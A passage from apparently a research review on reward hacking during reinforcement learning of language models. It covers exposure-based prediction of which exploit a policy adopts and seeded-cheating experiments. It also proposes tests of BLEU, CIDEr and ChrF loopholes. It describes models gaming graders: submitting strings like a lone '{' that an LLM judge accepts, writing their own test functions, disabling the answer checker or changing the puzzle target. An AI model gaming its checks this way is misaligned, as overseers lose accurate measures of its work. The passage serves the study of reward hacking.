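Lyu and colleagues measured how often a GRPO policy must be rewarded for an exploit before adopting it. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, with another language model as the judge. Such judges sometimes accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. For each pattern, the group computed its exposure before training:

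$$E=N\,\hat p\,f$$

$N$ is the number of answers per training step (256 in these runs), $\hat p$ is the rate at which the starting policy writes the pattern, and $f$ is the share of problems on which the judge accepts it. So exposure is the expected number of rewarded exploits per step.

The original model wrote such patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers. The group therefore added 14 patterns to a short supervised phase, each making up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. Policies exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and the pattern that took hold first always had the highest exposure. That pattern was also the one the judge accepted most often in only 6 of the 12 runs. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold within the 300 steps.

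Without seeding, the exposure would have been below 0.03 rewarded exploits per step even if the judge had accepted every such answer. That is about eight in 300 steps, while the successful exploits had needed hundreds. One unseeded run produced five of these answers among 76,800, but they never became habitual. At a constant rate of 0.03 per step, 500 rewarded exploits would take about 17,000 steps, so a much longer run might have ended differently.

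Difficulty also mattered, since policies exploited the judge only on problems that the initial model rarely solved. In a group of eight, an accepted answer gets an advantage of about 2.5 if it is the only one accepted, but only 0.35 if seven are. Training therefore reinforces an exploit most strongly where legitimate answers usually fail. This differs under BLEU, which gives almost every ordinary translation partial credit.

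### Why the initial probability does not settle the timing

Deng and colleagues found that a policy that cheats more at the start does not always reach habitual cheating sooner. In most of their runs, a model could earn full reward by writing its own test function in place of a real solution. They recorded the training step at which half of the outputs cheated. With the same initial policy, that step shifted with the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of samples per problem. Using more samples or starting with easy problems could make it come earlier. Problem orders they chose with a simulator delayed it by 97% on average.

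This qualifies the exposure result but doesn't contradict it. Lyu and colleagues mainly predicted which of several patterns would win within one run, where the patterns shared the same optimizer and problems, whereas Deng and colleagues compared different policies and training recipes.

Seeded examples have also led models to loopholes in programming tasks. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles together with the file that checked the answers. Two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then used supervised learning to train models that hadn't learned to cheat on about 15,600 examples, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Several of these models began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and two reached cheating rates of 80% to 90% during training. Llama3.1-8B never began to cheat,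 so exposure to examples isn't always enough.

The examples may also influence which exploit a model adopts. A seeded 7-billion-parameter model disabled the check, while an unseeded 3-billion-parameter model changed the puzzle's target number to one it could reach. The models also differed in size, so seeding may not be the only cause.

A low rate of reward hacking partway through training is weak evidence that the rate will stay low. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a probe for early signs of reward hacking. Models that hacked in fewer than 5% of outputs but scored high on the probe were forecast to hack in 37% twenty steps later.

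Training can also reach outputs that repeated sampling from the starting model misses. In *AuXSpec* (2026), a model trained to write program specifications solved 33 test problems that its starting model failed in 256 attempts each. The reverse happened for one problem. Such cases may be rare elsewhere, since *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) cites a rate of 0% to 1% on two mathematics tests. But training could reach a rare loophole this way.

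### Predictions for stronger search

Whether training will find a loophole depends on how likely the policy is to produce it at the start, how many samples training draws, and how partial versions of the loophole score. It also depends on whether the policy can earn the extra reward without seeing the reference. If BLEU is protected because the policy can't see the reference, stronger optimization should expose many loopholes in other metrics but still not produce scrambled translations.

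Drawing four times as many captions per step when training on CIDEr should make broken endings common in about a quarter as many steps. If the timing doesn't change, then for metrics that give partial credit, how often a model samples a loophole is a poor guide to when it will learn it. Under BLEU, drawing more samples should not increase the share of scrambled translations.

Seeding a model with examples of a loophole is the most direct way to test whether the policy misses it because it rarely samples it or because it can't see the reference. Someone could fine-tune a translation model until 2% of its outputs are its own translations with the two halves swapped, then train it on BLEU without an anchor. With 256 samples per step, the policy would see about five scrambled translations each time, so they would no longer be too rare to learn from. Their share should still shrink, because a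 scramble chosen without seeing the reference should on average score no higher than the normal order. If their share grows and BLEU rises on new sentences, the hidden-reference explanation is wrong. Under ChrF, seeded translations that list alternative wordings should become more common.

A program could add swapped references, like the one that scored 0.83, to the MRT candidates as off-policy examples. The policy might well learn to scramble its output, because these examples would outscore its own translations on the training sentences. On new sentences, it could only rearrange its own translations, so its BLEU score should not rise above that of a policy that keeps the normal order. A higher score from scrambled output would refute this prediction.

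Jon and Bojar's editing search could run ten times longer under BLEU with the reference hidden. It would need to compare candidates with fresh translations, so that no candidate gains from matching itself. Most results would probably still be ordinary translations. If most of them turn into gibberish that scores higher against real references, BLEU has a loophole that a policy could learn. A policy trained on texts from the corresponding ChrF search would probably learn to distort new translations and raise their ChrF scores.

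Removing the ordinary loss that anchors training should bring back fragments in summarizers trained on ROUGE-L. In translation models trained on BLEU, removing it should change output length by a few percent at most and leave word order intact. Readers could test this by comparing outputs from runs with and without that loss at the same BLEU score.

Training for ten times as many updates should give the model time to learn rare exploits that work without the reference, especially when partial versions also earn reward. For BLEU, a sign of this would be a score that keeps rising on new sentences while blinded raters rate the translations lower. If the score and the ratings fall together, overfitting or unstable training is the more likely cause.
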